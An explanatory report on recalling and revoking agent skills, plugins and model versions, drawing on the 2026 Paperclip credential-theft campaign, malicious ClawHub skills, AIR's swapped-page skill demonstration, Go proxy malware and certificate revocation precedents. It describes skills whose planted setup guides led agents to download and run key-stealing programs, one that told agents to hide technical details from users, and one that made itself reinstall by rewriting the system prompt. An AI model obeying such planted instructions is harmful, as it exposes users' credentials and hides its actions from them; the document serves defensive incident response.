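# Revoking instructions, skills and model versions after they have spread through fleets of AI agents

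## How instructions reach agents and what revoking them means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task. Much of what an agent does follows from text written by the company that made the model, the company that deployed it, or a stranger who published an add-on in a public catalogue. A fleet is all the running agents that use the same instructions, add-ons or model, whoever operates them. Revocation means declaring one of those shared items invalid so that the agents already holding it stop using it. Software makers and the issuers of website certificates have long had to do this. The practice is new for agents, and a theft campaign in the summer of 2026 exposed gaps in it.

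On 2 July 2026 an attacker set up a look-alike of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on the code-hosting site GitHub, using Paperclip's own public code. The code included several skills, which are folders of written instructions for agents. By 5 July the copied skills, still harmless, were listed on skills.sh, a public catalogue run by the company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched the machine for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent out what it found. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day. The security firm noticed the skills late on 1 August, when they were still on the site's trending list with more than 1.7 million combined installs. Vercel and GitHub took everything down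 within twelve hours of the firm's report, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that republish skills, and on users' machines. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* pointed out that each user had to delete the copies on their machine by hand.

The 1.7 million figure counts downloads, and nobody knows how many victims it represents. It combines the counts for a whole family of skills, so one person could easily be counted several times, and it includes some installs from the six days when the skills were clean. It also misses some installs, because users can turn off install reporting, according to skills.sh's *Privacy*. Vercel's *skills*, the installer's manual, says reporting turns off automatically on servers that build and test software, which were among the malware's targets. The site collects no personal information about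 who installs a skill, which is good for privacy but left Vercel with no list of people to warn.

### The parts of an agent

A model version is one fixed set of trained numbers, called weights, that a developer releases under a name. A host program, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sends the model text and carries out the actions the model requests. The model's context is the text it can take into account at a given moment. The context begins with the system prompt, where the operator sets the agent's role and limits for the whole session.

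In Agent Skills' open standard, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts or reference documents. Agents load skills in stages: they read only the names and descriptions at startup, read the full SKILL.md when a task matches a description, and then open other files or run scripts as the instructions require. The Paperclip attacker exploited this by putting the malicious command in a secondary document that an agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed it.

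*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and a skill as a reusable procedure that may call many tools and persists from one session to the next. Agents often get their tools from a tool server, a program that offers them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server can supply tools that the model decides to call, data that the application attaches, and prompt templates that the user picks. Tools and data can therefore give the model new text that the user did not choose. In a recall, the operator of a remote server can change it for all users at once, but if users have installed the server on their own machines, each copy has to be found.

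Anthropic describes a Claude Code plugin as a directory of skills, tool servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and other components that install and load as one unit. A bad skill may therefore arrive inside a plugin whose name doesn't indicate that the skill is there.

Memory is whatever carries over between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for Claude Code: files of standing instructions that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes. According to the same page, the model treats this text as context and may not follow it strictly, whereas the host program enforces its own settings whatever the model does. An organisation can therefore try to stop a bad skill by writing "do not use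 this" where the agent will read it or by blocking the action in the host program, but only the block works if the model doesn't follow the note.

### The path of one instruction

The malicious setup guide originated in the attacker's GitHub repository, where either the attacker or GitHub could delete it. GitHub did, and Vercel deleted the listing on skills.sh. Neither company could remove the skills from sites that had republished them, because each site has its own operator. Deleting a plugin's entry from a Claude Code plugin marketplace doesn't delete the plugin, because the marketplace only lists where to fetch each plugin.

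When a user installs a skill from skills.sh, the installer writes the files to that user's machine, by default in a folder inside the current project. Vercel intends the user to commit this folder to the project's shared repository so that the whole team has the skill. One developer's install can therefore reach twenty colleagues who have never visited skills.sh and who aren't included in the install count. After that, only the user, a colleague with access to the repository, or an employer who manages the machines can delete the files. Somebody has to run a command to update or remove the skill.

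This inertia can protect users or leave them exposed. A user who installed a Paperclip skill on 8 July and never updated it kept the clean text and avoided the change of 11 July, while one who installed it on 12 July kept the malicious text, and the events of 2 August did not alter that copy. Users who did update got no new request for consent, because a user's approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its contents (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

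The instruction passes from the folder into the model's context. The name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at startup, so a malicious description can affect an agent that never uses the skill. The rest of the skill enters the context when the agent activates it. Deleting the file after that does not remove the text from a running session; the user or the host program has to end the session. Plugins work similarly. Anthropic distinguishes between plugins enabled in the user's settings, plugins on disk and plugins loaded in a session. A session loads its plugins at startup or when the user reloads them.

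The agent may then record in its notes what the malicious guide claimed, such as that Paperclip installs only from a certain repository. A user who knows to look can open the notes and delete the line, but an organisation's IT department directly manages only the instruction file it distributes. Li and colleagues give such entries as the reason that deleting a malicious skill is not enough. The Next Web reported a cruder method, in which a malicious skill contained an instruction to rewrite the agent's system prompt so that the skill would reinstall itself after deletion.

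Finally, the agent may pass the instruction to other agents in a message, and then only the operators of those agents can clear it. Li and colleagues infer this danger from agents' trust in one another's messages and from earlier work on prompts that copy themselves. They found no documented case involving skills, so for now this route is only plausible.

System prompts and models can reach agents by a much shorter path. A company that keeps the text or weights on its own servers can replace them for every agent that depends on them. A model whose weights people have downloaded is in the same position as an installed skill.

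### Removal, revocation, recall, rollback and retirement

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide which agents a measure reaches.

- **Removal** is deleting an item from the place that distributes it. Vercel and GitHub did this. It stops new installs from that place and does nothing about old ones.
- **Revocation** is declaring an item invalid so that those who already hold it stop using it. It takes an exact way to identify the item, a channel to the holders, and a host program or person that acts on the message.
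- **Recall** is the whole effort to find, stop, replace and repair, including a check of the result. For Paperclip users it included replacing every key and password the malware might have read, since deleting a skill does not return a stolen key.
- **Rollback** is putting an earlier version back in service. The Paperclip case shows its limits. The files of 5 July were harmless, but they belonged to a thief, and the sensible replacement was the genuine Paperclip skill.
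- **Retirement** is the planned end of an item that has aged or been superseded, normally with notice. Jiang and colleagues put it in the last stage of a skill's life, where maintainers watch for drift and failure and then revise, replace or retire the skill.

The removal on 2 August was quick, and Li and colleagues conclude from it that response time is not the binding constraint. A skill is a folder of plain files that a user copies, and an agent does not fetch it again from an authoritative source at each use, so the framework has no way to send a revocation to the copies. They say that closing this gap would require a revocation channel, which the specification does not define, and they class the problem as open.

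This finding is based on the specification and the record of incidents, and is illustrated by a single campaign. The account goes too far in saying that, because there were seven identical copies of the setup guide, removing any one left the others reachable. In Zenity's reconstruction, all seven were in the same repository, which GitHub removed whole. The central claim still holds because it rests on the design of the format, but it applies to the shared format and not to every product built on it. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation use managed settings to block marketplaces and force plugins onto its members' machines. This gives some companies control over their own staff's agents, but it gives no such control to the publisher of a skill or the catalogue that listed it.

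The closest thing to a revocation notice in the Paperclip case was an appendix to Zenity Labs' report. It listed the names of the bad repositories and packages and the digital fingerprints of the malicious files. This identified the items exactly, but each user still had to hear about the appendix, search for matches and act on any they found.

### How long a recall takes

The time from when an instruction turns bad until the last agent stops following it has four parts. Somebody has to *detect* the fault, and somebody with the authority has to *decide* to withdraw the instruction. The decision then has to be *delivered* to every machine that holds a copy, and each machine has to *apply* it by deleting the file, ending the session or refusing the next use.

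The Paperclip campaign went undetected for three weeks, from 11 July to the night of 1 August. The decision to act and the removal at the source together took less than twelve hours, so even an instant takedown would have saved half a day at most. Users with installed copies could learn of the remedy only from news reports and Zenity's own page, and nobody has published how many have applied it.

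The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. One was detected in under two hours and the other within an hour. Fast detection did not by itself stop the downloads, which PyPI continued to record for both packages until 26 July, thirteen days after the first warning. Zenity gives no reason for the lag. Some of those downloads may have been automated copying, so the number of people harmed in that time is unknown.

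Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of a recall, since a fleet in which one forgotten machine holds out for a month is better off than one in which every machine holds out for a week. Exposure corrects for this. It is the number of agents still following a bad instruction multiplied by the hours they follow it, in agent-hours: ten agents that follow it for three hours make 30. When the number falls over time, exposure is the area under the curve. If *N*(*t*) agents are still following the instruction *t* hours after the revocation, then

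exposure = ∫ *N*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 until *N* reaches zero.

Agent-hours count every hour equally, but harm often accumulates unevenly. The Paperclip malware stole a machine's keys in one run, so further hours added little harm. Agent-hours track harm much better when a fault does damage steadily, such as a wrong refund rule in a customer-service agent. In both cases, exposure measures the opportunity for damage, which is the part a recall can reduce.

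An invented fleet of 10,000 agents lets us compare methods by this measure. All of the agents use a skill that its publisher revokes at a known moment. Every four hours, 9,500 of them contact a status service, a server that reports whether an item is still valid. Their contact times are spread evenly across the four hours. The other 500 lose contact with the service at the moment of revocation, perhaps because their network has started to block it. They keep working with the skill and regain contact evenly over the next 14 days.

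## Finding every copy

In that fleet, the 9,500 connected agents keep using the skill for an average of two hours, a total of 19,000 agent-hours. The 500 disconnected agents keep using it for an average of seven days, a total of 84,000 agent-hours. The disconnected twentieth of the fleet therefore produces about four-fifths of the exposure. Even this estimate assumes that the status service can recognise the skill on every machine. An agent with a copy under a different name could check with the service every four hours and be told each time that its skill is valid.

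A recall therefore needs a description of the bad item that matches every copy, including those its publisher has never seen, without matching harmless items.

### What to match on

A content hash is a short string of digits computed from a file or folder. Identical files give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A match is almost never a false alarm, so a program can act on it without asking anyone. Hashes also protect privacy, because a program can look one up without sending the file. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-checking service, described agent add-ons that look up hashes, including one for OpenClaw that by default checks instruction files such as SKILL.md by hash only, so private prompts stay on the machine. If users turn on hard blocking, it blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged, so an edited copy of a known bad file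 would get through.

What goes into the hash also matters. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public catalogue of skills. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes one hash for a bundle containing the skill's files, publisher details and version history. Two publishers who list identical instructions should therefore get different hashes. An operator looking for copies would do better to hash each file separately and leave out the publisher's details.

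A search by name and version finds copies whose text has changed, but misses any copy with a new name. A search by publisher finds everything from one account, including skills that nobody has examined, but misses anything the attacker publishes from another account. A similarity search compares the texts and reports every skill that overlaps with the bad one by more than a chosen amount, but it also produces false alarms.

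In an invented example, an attacker copies a genuine skill for reading invoices, renames it invoice-reader, adds a command that downloads a program, and publishes the result as version 1.2 from an account called northtools. A second account then republishes the skill as bill-helper, a user edits the installed copy on a laptop to suit the company's invoices, and an archive stores the published folder unchanged.

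To measure the Jaccard similarity of two texts, a program cuts each into short runs of words, then divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. Suppose invoice-reader has 400 runs, ten of them from the planted command. Renaming changes six, so bill-helper scores 394/406, or 0.97. The user's edits replace 20, which gives 380/420, or 0.90. The genuine skill differs in the six runs that contain the name and lacks the ten from the command, so it scores 384/406, or 0.95.

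| Skill | Hash of the folder | Name and version | Publisher | Similarity of 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | missed | missed | missed | found (0.97) |
| Edited copy | missed | found | found, if the install record survives | found (0.90) |
| Archived copy | found | found | missed | found (1.00) |
| Genuine skill | left alone | left alone | left alone | false alarm (0.95) |

The folder hash misses the renamed copy because a skill's name is part of SKILL.md, so changing the name changes the hash. No similarity threshold sorts these four correctly, since any threshold high enough to exclude the genuine skill also misses the edited copy. This problem will be common because attackers often start from a real skill, as the Paperclip attacker did. A person has to review similarity matches before anyone deletes anything.

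Searching for the address in the planted command works better here, because all three copies contain it and the genuine skill doesn't. Real campaigns often reuse addresses. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes one actor who submitted several skills that had different cover stories but led to the same server. It also describes groups of skills from separate authors that shared live servers. An attacker can still give every copy its own address. Many malicious files are hosted on ordinary sites such as GitHub, so the search has to use the exact page, not the whole site.

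### Duplicates and comebacks on ClawHub

Copying is common even where nobody intends harm. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026, from 17,130 authors. They grouped skills whose SKILL.md files and scripts had an estimated Jaccard similarity of 0.85 or more, which produced 2,538 clusters of near-identical skills. Two of the researchers checked 100 clusters by hand and judged 97 to be genuine duplicates. A fifth of the clusters involved copying between different authors, so a recall that named only one author would miss copies in roughly 500 clusters.

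The method detects copying reliably, but the 97% doesn't measure how often a recall based on similarity would withdraw a harmless skill, because the genuine invoice skill above would also count as a true duplicate of the malicious one. Duplication does spread honest mistakes. One skill for booking company travel, which puts text from the user's request into system commands without checking it, appears in the catalogue as four near-identical copies, so withdrawing one would leave three available.

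Attackers also relist malicious skills after a removal. On 2 February 2026 the security firm Snyk identified a malicious skill named "clawhub", which posed as the official tool for managing skills and had 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it the next day, but a Snyk engineer found it relisted as "clawdhub1" later that day. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the new listing had nearly 100 installs by the time the firm published its warning, in which it told users to look for both names under a single account. A ban on that account would probably have covered the second listing too, but only until the attacker opened another account. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) reports that clones of a flagged skill often appear within hours.

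Naming publishers can still save a lot of work. Li and colleagues report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills in the largest campaign on ClawHub to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. A notice could have listed those twelve accounts instead of 1,184 hashes. But ClawHub required only that an account be a week old and did not verify its owner, so an attacker could prepare replacements in advance. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues found that attackers often republish the same malicious skill under new names or accounts. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind five malicious skills after Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had found the skills still available between February and May 2026.

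Archives are another source of copies. OpenClaw keeps a public repository on GitHub that is meant to hold every version of every ClawHub skill. By 14 February 2026, other GitHub users had made 294 copies of that repository, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. According to the notice on one copy, it may contain malicious skills, which the maintainers keep for a short time for analysis. If OpenClaw deletes a skill from its archive, the skill may remain in the 294 copies.

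### What Go's module proxy kept

The best measurement of how copies outlast their source comes from Go, a programming language common in cloud software. Developers build Go programs from modules, which are packages of reusable code, most of them hosted on GitHub. Go's tools can download a module through Google's public proxy, which keeps a copy of each version it serves. Developers can therefore rebuild a program exactly even after a module's author has deleted the code, but malicious versions also remain available after GitHub has removed their repositories.

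Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, studied a campaign in which attackers added hidden code to legitimate modules and republished them from their own accounts. The code downloaded and ran a program as soon as a developer's software loaded the module. Between March and June 2025, the researchers searched GitHub for these modules, starting from a public report and following the fake accounts that had given the malicious repositories stars, GitHub's form of a "like". They found 2,113 repositories.

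They then searched Go's public index, which lists the versions that the proxy has made available. From 12.3 million entries they selected 60,232 candidates that first appeared in March 2025 or later and had the same module name as another owner's module. A scanner checked each candidate for code that downloads something from the web and runs it. It flagged 2,297, of which eight were legitimate installers for tools such as Docker and Homebrew that use the same kind of command. Removing these left 2,289 malicious versions.

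Only 390 items appeared in both collections, so a responder who relied on either list alone would have missed most of the other. The GitHub search missed 1,899 of the 2,289 versions in the index (83%). The index lacked 1,723 of the repositories found on GitHub, presumably because nobody had fetched them through the proxy. The GitHub search also became less complete over time, because by August 1,586 of the 2,289 indexed versions (69%) no longer had a visible repository.

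Two tests then measured whether modules remained available after their repositories disappeared. The smaller test used the 390 items in both collections. By June, 74 of their repositories had gone from GitHub, but the proxy still served all 74 modules in July. The larger test used the 1,586 versions whose repositories had disappeared by August. According to the researchers' download records, the proxy had served 1,577 of them (99.4%) in July. The researchers had downloaded the other nine directly from GitHub after the proxy download failed, so they could not count those as available from the proxy.

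The smaller test is the stronger evidence because the researchers confirmed that the repositories were gone before requesting the modules from the proxy. In the larger test, any repository that disappeared between July and August did so after the researchers had queried the proxy, and they did not query it again. The 99.4% therefore shows that nearly all of these versions had reached the proxy, while the 74 out of 74 shows that a GitHub takedown did not remove the modules from the proxy. Both figures come from one campaign and one year of the public index. They exclude private proxies and direct downloads, and nobody knows how many developers installed the modules.

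The gap can be at least partly closed. After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 live repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. Bae and Yagemann propose a public, machine-readable list of such actions, with the module, version and time of each. Responders could then see which versions the proxy still offers, even after the repository is gone.

Skills are harder to trace than Go modules because they have no single operator and no index. The researchers could search the Go index, and the operator of the proxy that preserved the malware could withdraw a version from everyone who used the proxy.

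### When the instruction is on a web page

A hash covers only the files in the folder. If a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, whoever controls the page can change those instructions without changing the folder or its hash.

The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026) examined the file in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found that it told the agent to treat an outside documentation page as "ground truth", install any missing software, and spare the user the technical details. The link went to an address that AIR controlled, which at first led to the real Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script, according to The Next Web's *A fake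 AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The script only collected the user's email address, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. It presumably counted the email addresses it received. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the number, and The Next Web noted that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The method is easier to verify, because Hoppe found the file, link included, still in a public repository in September, three months after AIR published its account.

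In a recall of this skill, an operator could still use a hash to find unedited copies, but not to distinguish agents that had read the harmless page from those that had run the script, because both groups held the same files. To distinguish them, the operator needs to know when each agent opened the page, and ideally needs a saved copy or hash of what it received. Approval by hash has the same weakness, since a reviewer who approves the folder also accepts whatever the page may contain later. Recalling by publisher wouldn't help either, because the repository that accepted AIR's skill held 156 skills, and all of them would have been withdrawn to stop one.

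Blocking an outside address would stop every skill that links to it, whatever the skill's name or hash. Pinning ties an installation to one reviewed version of a skill, but it doesn't prevent changes to the page at that address. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* also reported in September 2026 that version pinning in four major coding agents had flaws.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched outside code or instructions that a reviewer could not verify. One of their examples, a skill from the site moltbook.com, runs every few hours without supervision, checks for a new version of its own instructions and overwrites the old ones. A hash taken at installation may be out of date the same day, and the site's operator can change what all its users' agents do. An honest operator could use the same mechanism to withdraw a bad instruction within hours, which no ordinary skill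 publisher can do.

### The inventory to have ready

An operator has to collect most of this information before anything goes wrong, because removal can destroy the evidence. According to OpenClaw, when ClawHub hides or blocks a skill, the listing may disappear from public search and installation and remain visible only to the skill's owner. An operator that kept no copy or hash of the skill may then have nothing to compare with the files on its machines.

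Installers already keep part of the record in a lock file, which lists what they have installed and where it came from. AgentSkills CLI's *Lock files* shows an entry with the skill's name, source repository, path, folder hash, and when it was installed and last updated. The format in Astro's *lockfile* adds the branch or version and whether the skill updates automatically. Astro's format records no hash for a skill installed from a local folder, so a copy that a colleague passed on by hand is the hardest to identify. Astro advises users to store the file in the project's shared repository, where an employer can search it.

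A lock file covers only the skills that its own installer put on the machine. If the installer deletes a skill's entry when a user removes the skill, the operator also loses the evidence that it was ever there, while any key it stole remains in use. Operators can keep that evidence by saving old versions of the lock file. Hashes from different tools may not match either. ClawHub uses SHA-256, which produces 64 digits, whereas the folder hash in AgentSkills CLI's example has 40, so someone would have to recompute one from the files before comparing them.

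A bill of materials can list faulty models and tool servers, which a skill installer's lock file would not include. Snyk says its AI-BOM command searches an organisation's code and lists models, agents, tool servers, datasets and plugins. But this search would presumably miss a skill in an employee's personal folder, and the list doesn't show when an agent last used a component. The ClawHub catalogue records each skill's publisher, version history and bundle hash, but not which of an employer's machines have the skill.

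A usable inventory joins these records and adds what none of them is designed to hold.

| What to record | What it answers in a recall | Where an operator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Item, with name and version | Who has something under this name? | Lock files; bill of materials for models, plugins and tool servers |
| Hash of each file | Who has an exact copy, whatever its name? | Computed at installation; lock files give one for the folder |
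| Source | Who installed from this publisher or archive? | Lock files; OpenClaw's install records |
| Machine | Where does somebody have to delete it? | The location of each lock file, or a search of the disks |
| Agent | Whose sessions and notes need checking? | The host program's settings |
| Times loaded | Who used it after it turned bad? | The host program's logs, if it keeps them |
| Linked addresses | Who has a disguised copy, or depends on a page that changed? | A text search of all the skill's files |
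| Credentials in reach | Which keys and passwords need replacing? | A list of the accounts and keys available on each machine |

Logs of when each copy was loaded are worth keeping. In the Paperclip case, an operator with only installation dates could not tell whether a machine with an early, clean copy had later updated it, or whether an agent had then opened the setup guide. The list of credentials matters most when both happened, because an operator can't replace keys it doesn't know were there. Li and colleagues report that the malware in ClawHub's largest campaign collected keys for AI services, login keys for other machines, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

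## Deciding to revoke: authority, deadlines and mistakes

Once an operator knows where the copies are, somebody has to decide whether to stop them, usually before anyone is sure what the item does. A warning tells operators about the problem and lets them decide what to do. A suspension stops the item temporarily but keeps the files, so operators can restore it. A revocation is final, and operators who depend on the item have to find a replacement. The choice among the three depends on how likely the item is to be bad, how much harm it does while it runs, and what stops working without it.

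### When to suspend before the facts are in

In a hypothetical example, a registry receives a report that a popular skill steals passwords. Its reviewers think there is a 10% chance the report is right and need six hours to check. If it is right, the skill is doing $50,000 of damage an hour. Suspending the skill would cost its users $2,000 an hour in lost work, and replacing it permanently would cost them $200,000.

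| Choice | Cost if the skill is malicious (10%) | Cost if it is harmless (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it running and investigate | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Suspend it and investigate | $212,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| Revoke it at once | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Suspension is the cheapest choice even though the skill is probably harmless. If *p* is the probability that the skill is malicious, *H* the damage per hour and *S* the hourly cost of suspension, suspending is cheaper than waiting whenever *p* is greater than *S*/*H*. Here that threshold is 2,000/50,000, or 4%, however long the investigation takes. Revoking at once is cheaper than suspending only when the reviewers are more than 94% sure that the skill is malicious.

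The threshold depends heavily on the cost of stopping. If the skill dispatched ambulances and each hour without it cost $40,000, the reviewers would need to be 80% sure before suspending it. *H* is usually a guess, and a tenfold error in it would change a threshold of 4% to 40%. A steady hourly rate also fits some attacks badly. For example, suspending the Paperclip skills would have protected only the machines that had not yet run the malware.

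A warning makes sense when losing the skill would disrupt some operators more than others, because a marketing team can stop using it while the ambulance service keeps it and watches it closely. A warning does not protect operators who never read it.

### The 24-hour and five-day rules

Website certificates provide a long record of what happens when the deadline for revocation is fixed in advance. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine site. An organisation called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. If the authority revokes it, browsers detect this mainly through lists that their makers compile, as Ristić (2025) describes in *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

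Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Until 2018, an authority had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if any of 15 reasons applied. The Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed the deadline because it could cause undue harm to site owners who could not replace a certificate in time, even when nobody was about to misuse it.

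The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* still give authorities 24 hours to revoke a certificate if its owner asks, if someone has obtained its secret key, or if the check on who controls the address was unreliable. Authorities have five days for most other faults, including misuse, inaccurate information and a breach of their own published policy. They may weigh the harm of revoking against the harm of waiting, but only to choose a date within the deadline. The Forum also forbids suspension, so authorities can't use the option that did the least harm in the invented example.

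### DigiCert in 2024

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found that it had been omitting an underscore from a code that some customers used to prove they controlled their domains. SANS, a security training organisation, counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. It considered the violation minor and very unlikely to cause trouble, but the rules still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours.

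According to the company's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), DigiCert filed a first notice at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but started the 24-hour clock at 22:36, when it had finished identifying the certificates and alerted customers. Critics in the public discussion thought this generous. One customer was Alegeus, which Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024) describes as a financial technology company in healthcare. Alegeus asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. The court granted it on 30 July, less than four hours before the deadline.

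The order protected one customer, but DigiCert then gave every customer up to 120 hours. It had planned to refuse all requests for delay, so it had no criteria for judging them. Once it allowed one exception, customers claimed exceptional circumstances faster than staff could review the claims. On 1 August DigiCert gave up sorting them and gave everyone who still needed time until 3 August, when it revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates.

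Some customers had mistaken the emailed notice for phishing, and others never saw it. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. DigiCert had also asked Google's Chrome team for its view, and the team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks.

To get a temporary restraining order, a customer has to show likely irreparable harm, a good chance of winning the case, a balance of hardship in its favour, and that the order serves the public interest, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but the court still issued the order. A registry or an agent company with similar terms should expect that a customer can still get a court to delay a revocation by a few days.

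### Let's Encrypt in 2020

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, found a comparable fault on 29 February 2020. Its software had sometimes failed to recheck whether a site's owner had forbidden it to issue certificates. The fault affected about three million certificates, and the deadline for revoking them was 03:00 UTC on 5 March.

The incident record, *Let's Encrypt*, opened by jaas, begins with a request for an exemption. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it grants no exemptions and that Let's Encrypt had to decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than missing the deadline. Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates by the deadline and left 1,336,893 in place. It gave top priority to 445 certificates for sites whose owners had an instruction in force forbidding Let's Encrypt to issue them. Owners had already replaced nearly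 all the others it revoked.

Let's Encrypt spared the rest more for the sake of visitors than of site owners. Most of the remaining certificates were in use, and people who met an error page would search for a way around it. The top search result at the time told Firefox users how to turn off revocation checks, and few of them would have turned the checks on again. Let's Encrypt then looked twice a week for certificates that had been replaced and revoked those too. The number left fell to 685,234 by 27 March and to zero by 29 May, partly because its certificates expire after 90 days.

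Those weekly counts add up to roughly 39 million certificate-days of exposure. Very little of that was dangerous, because harm required an unlikely sequence of events and Let's Encrypt had dealt with the 445 clearest cases first. It could sort its certificates because it had data on which ones were in use, while DigiCert tried to sort its customers by their explanations as its deadline approached. Under the current rules, the Let's Encrypt fault would carry a 24-hour deadline.

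### Mass revocation plans

Browser makers responded by requiring certificate authorities to prepare for revocations. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* sets out a policy, in effect since March 2025, that restates that Mozilla grants no exceptions to revocation deadlines. It also requires authorities to write cooperation with the deadlines into their customer contracts, keep a tested plan for revoking certificates in bulk, and have an outside assessor check the plan. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) made such plans a common requirement, with 29 authorities in favour and one abstaining. Since 1 December 2025, each authority has had to declare publicly that it has such a plan.

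A revocation plan must include measurable thresholds for activating it, up-to-date customer contacts, named roles, target times, and a list of automatic steps. Certificate authorities test the plan every year without revoking live certificates. Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its drill on a test system. It pretended it had missed a rule change and sent customers' software an automatic signal to renew.

The best result so far came in April 2026, when the authority SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, a thread on Mozilla's policy mailing list, called this a success for the planning rule. SSL.com's own statement, *Compliance Update* (2026), suggests another reason, since all the certificates came through ACME, a protocol that lets websites obtain and replace certificates automatically. Most of DigiCert's customers had no such automation, so comparing the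 two cases cannot separate the effect of planning from that of automation. A plan alone is not enough, because SHECA (2025), a Chinese authority, reported that it had followed its plan and still revoked a batch of only 6,920 certificates late.

### Strict deadlines or exceptions

The main argument for strict deadlines is that a site's visitors bear the risk of a delay but can't object when the authority and its customer negotiate one. The authority also has a commercial reason to please the customer. Exceptions also multiply, as DigiCert discovered within a day. Chrome's team complained in the same discussion that late revocation was becoming routine. Browser makers can punish late revocation. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Chrome had just announced it would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, after compliance failures that included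 many late revocations.

The events of July 2026 are good evidence for the other side. HARICA, a Greek certificate authority that serves universities, had written a Chrome deadline into its own policy document. Chrome postponed the deadline, but HARICA (2026) did not update the document, so it had to revoke certificates that Chrome would have accepted. Days later, HARICA (2026) disclosed another mismatch with the same document in a second incident report. In *HARICA* (2026), the German computing centre GWDG told administrators that they had to replace certificates they had already replaced the week before. In a letter that the Spanish academic network RedIRIS published as *HARICA nos informa de lo siguiente* (2026), HARICA said the certificates had "remained fully trustworthy" throughout.

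Such cases also encourage certificate authorities to write vaguer policies, since a precise promise is easier to break. According to CA/Browser Forum meeting notes, members raised this problem in 2026 and discussed allowing more time for revocation, or not requiring it at all, for some mismatches between a certificate and the authority's own documents.

The record supports strict deadlines for faults that can hurt someone, but gives little reason to apply them to clerical errors. It is also evidence against judging requests for more time one by one during an emergency. For agents, a company could set a deadline of hours for theft or hidden behaviour and days for ordinary defects. It could also agree in advance which critical services get longer, how long they get, and what they will use in the meantime. Mozilla requires certificate authorities to warn customers against using public certificates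 where they cannot tolerate prompt revocation. Similarly, a hospital that can't do without a public skill for a day needs a fallback before it installs the skill.

A deadline also needs a defined starting point. If the clock starts only when the operator finishes listing its copies, an operator with a poor inventory gets more time.

### Who can stop an agent

A certificate's owner and the certificate authority can start a revocation, and everyone else can only report a problem. Agents have no such common rule, and each party can stop the part it controls.

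| Who decides | What they can stop | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Skill author | Downloads from the author's own repository | Installed copies and copies on other sites |
| Registry | Its listing and the publisher's account | Installed copies, unless the host program checks with the registry |
| Maker of the host program | Any item the program is able to block | The same skill in a rival's program |
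| Employer | Items on machines and accounts it manages | Agents at other companies |
| Model provider | Access to the models it runs | The skill, once the user switches to another model |
| Regulator or court | Companies within its jurisdiction | Anonymous publishers and most people abroad |

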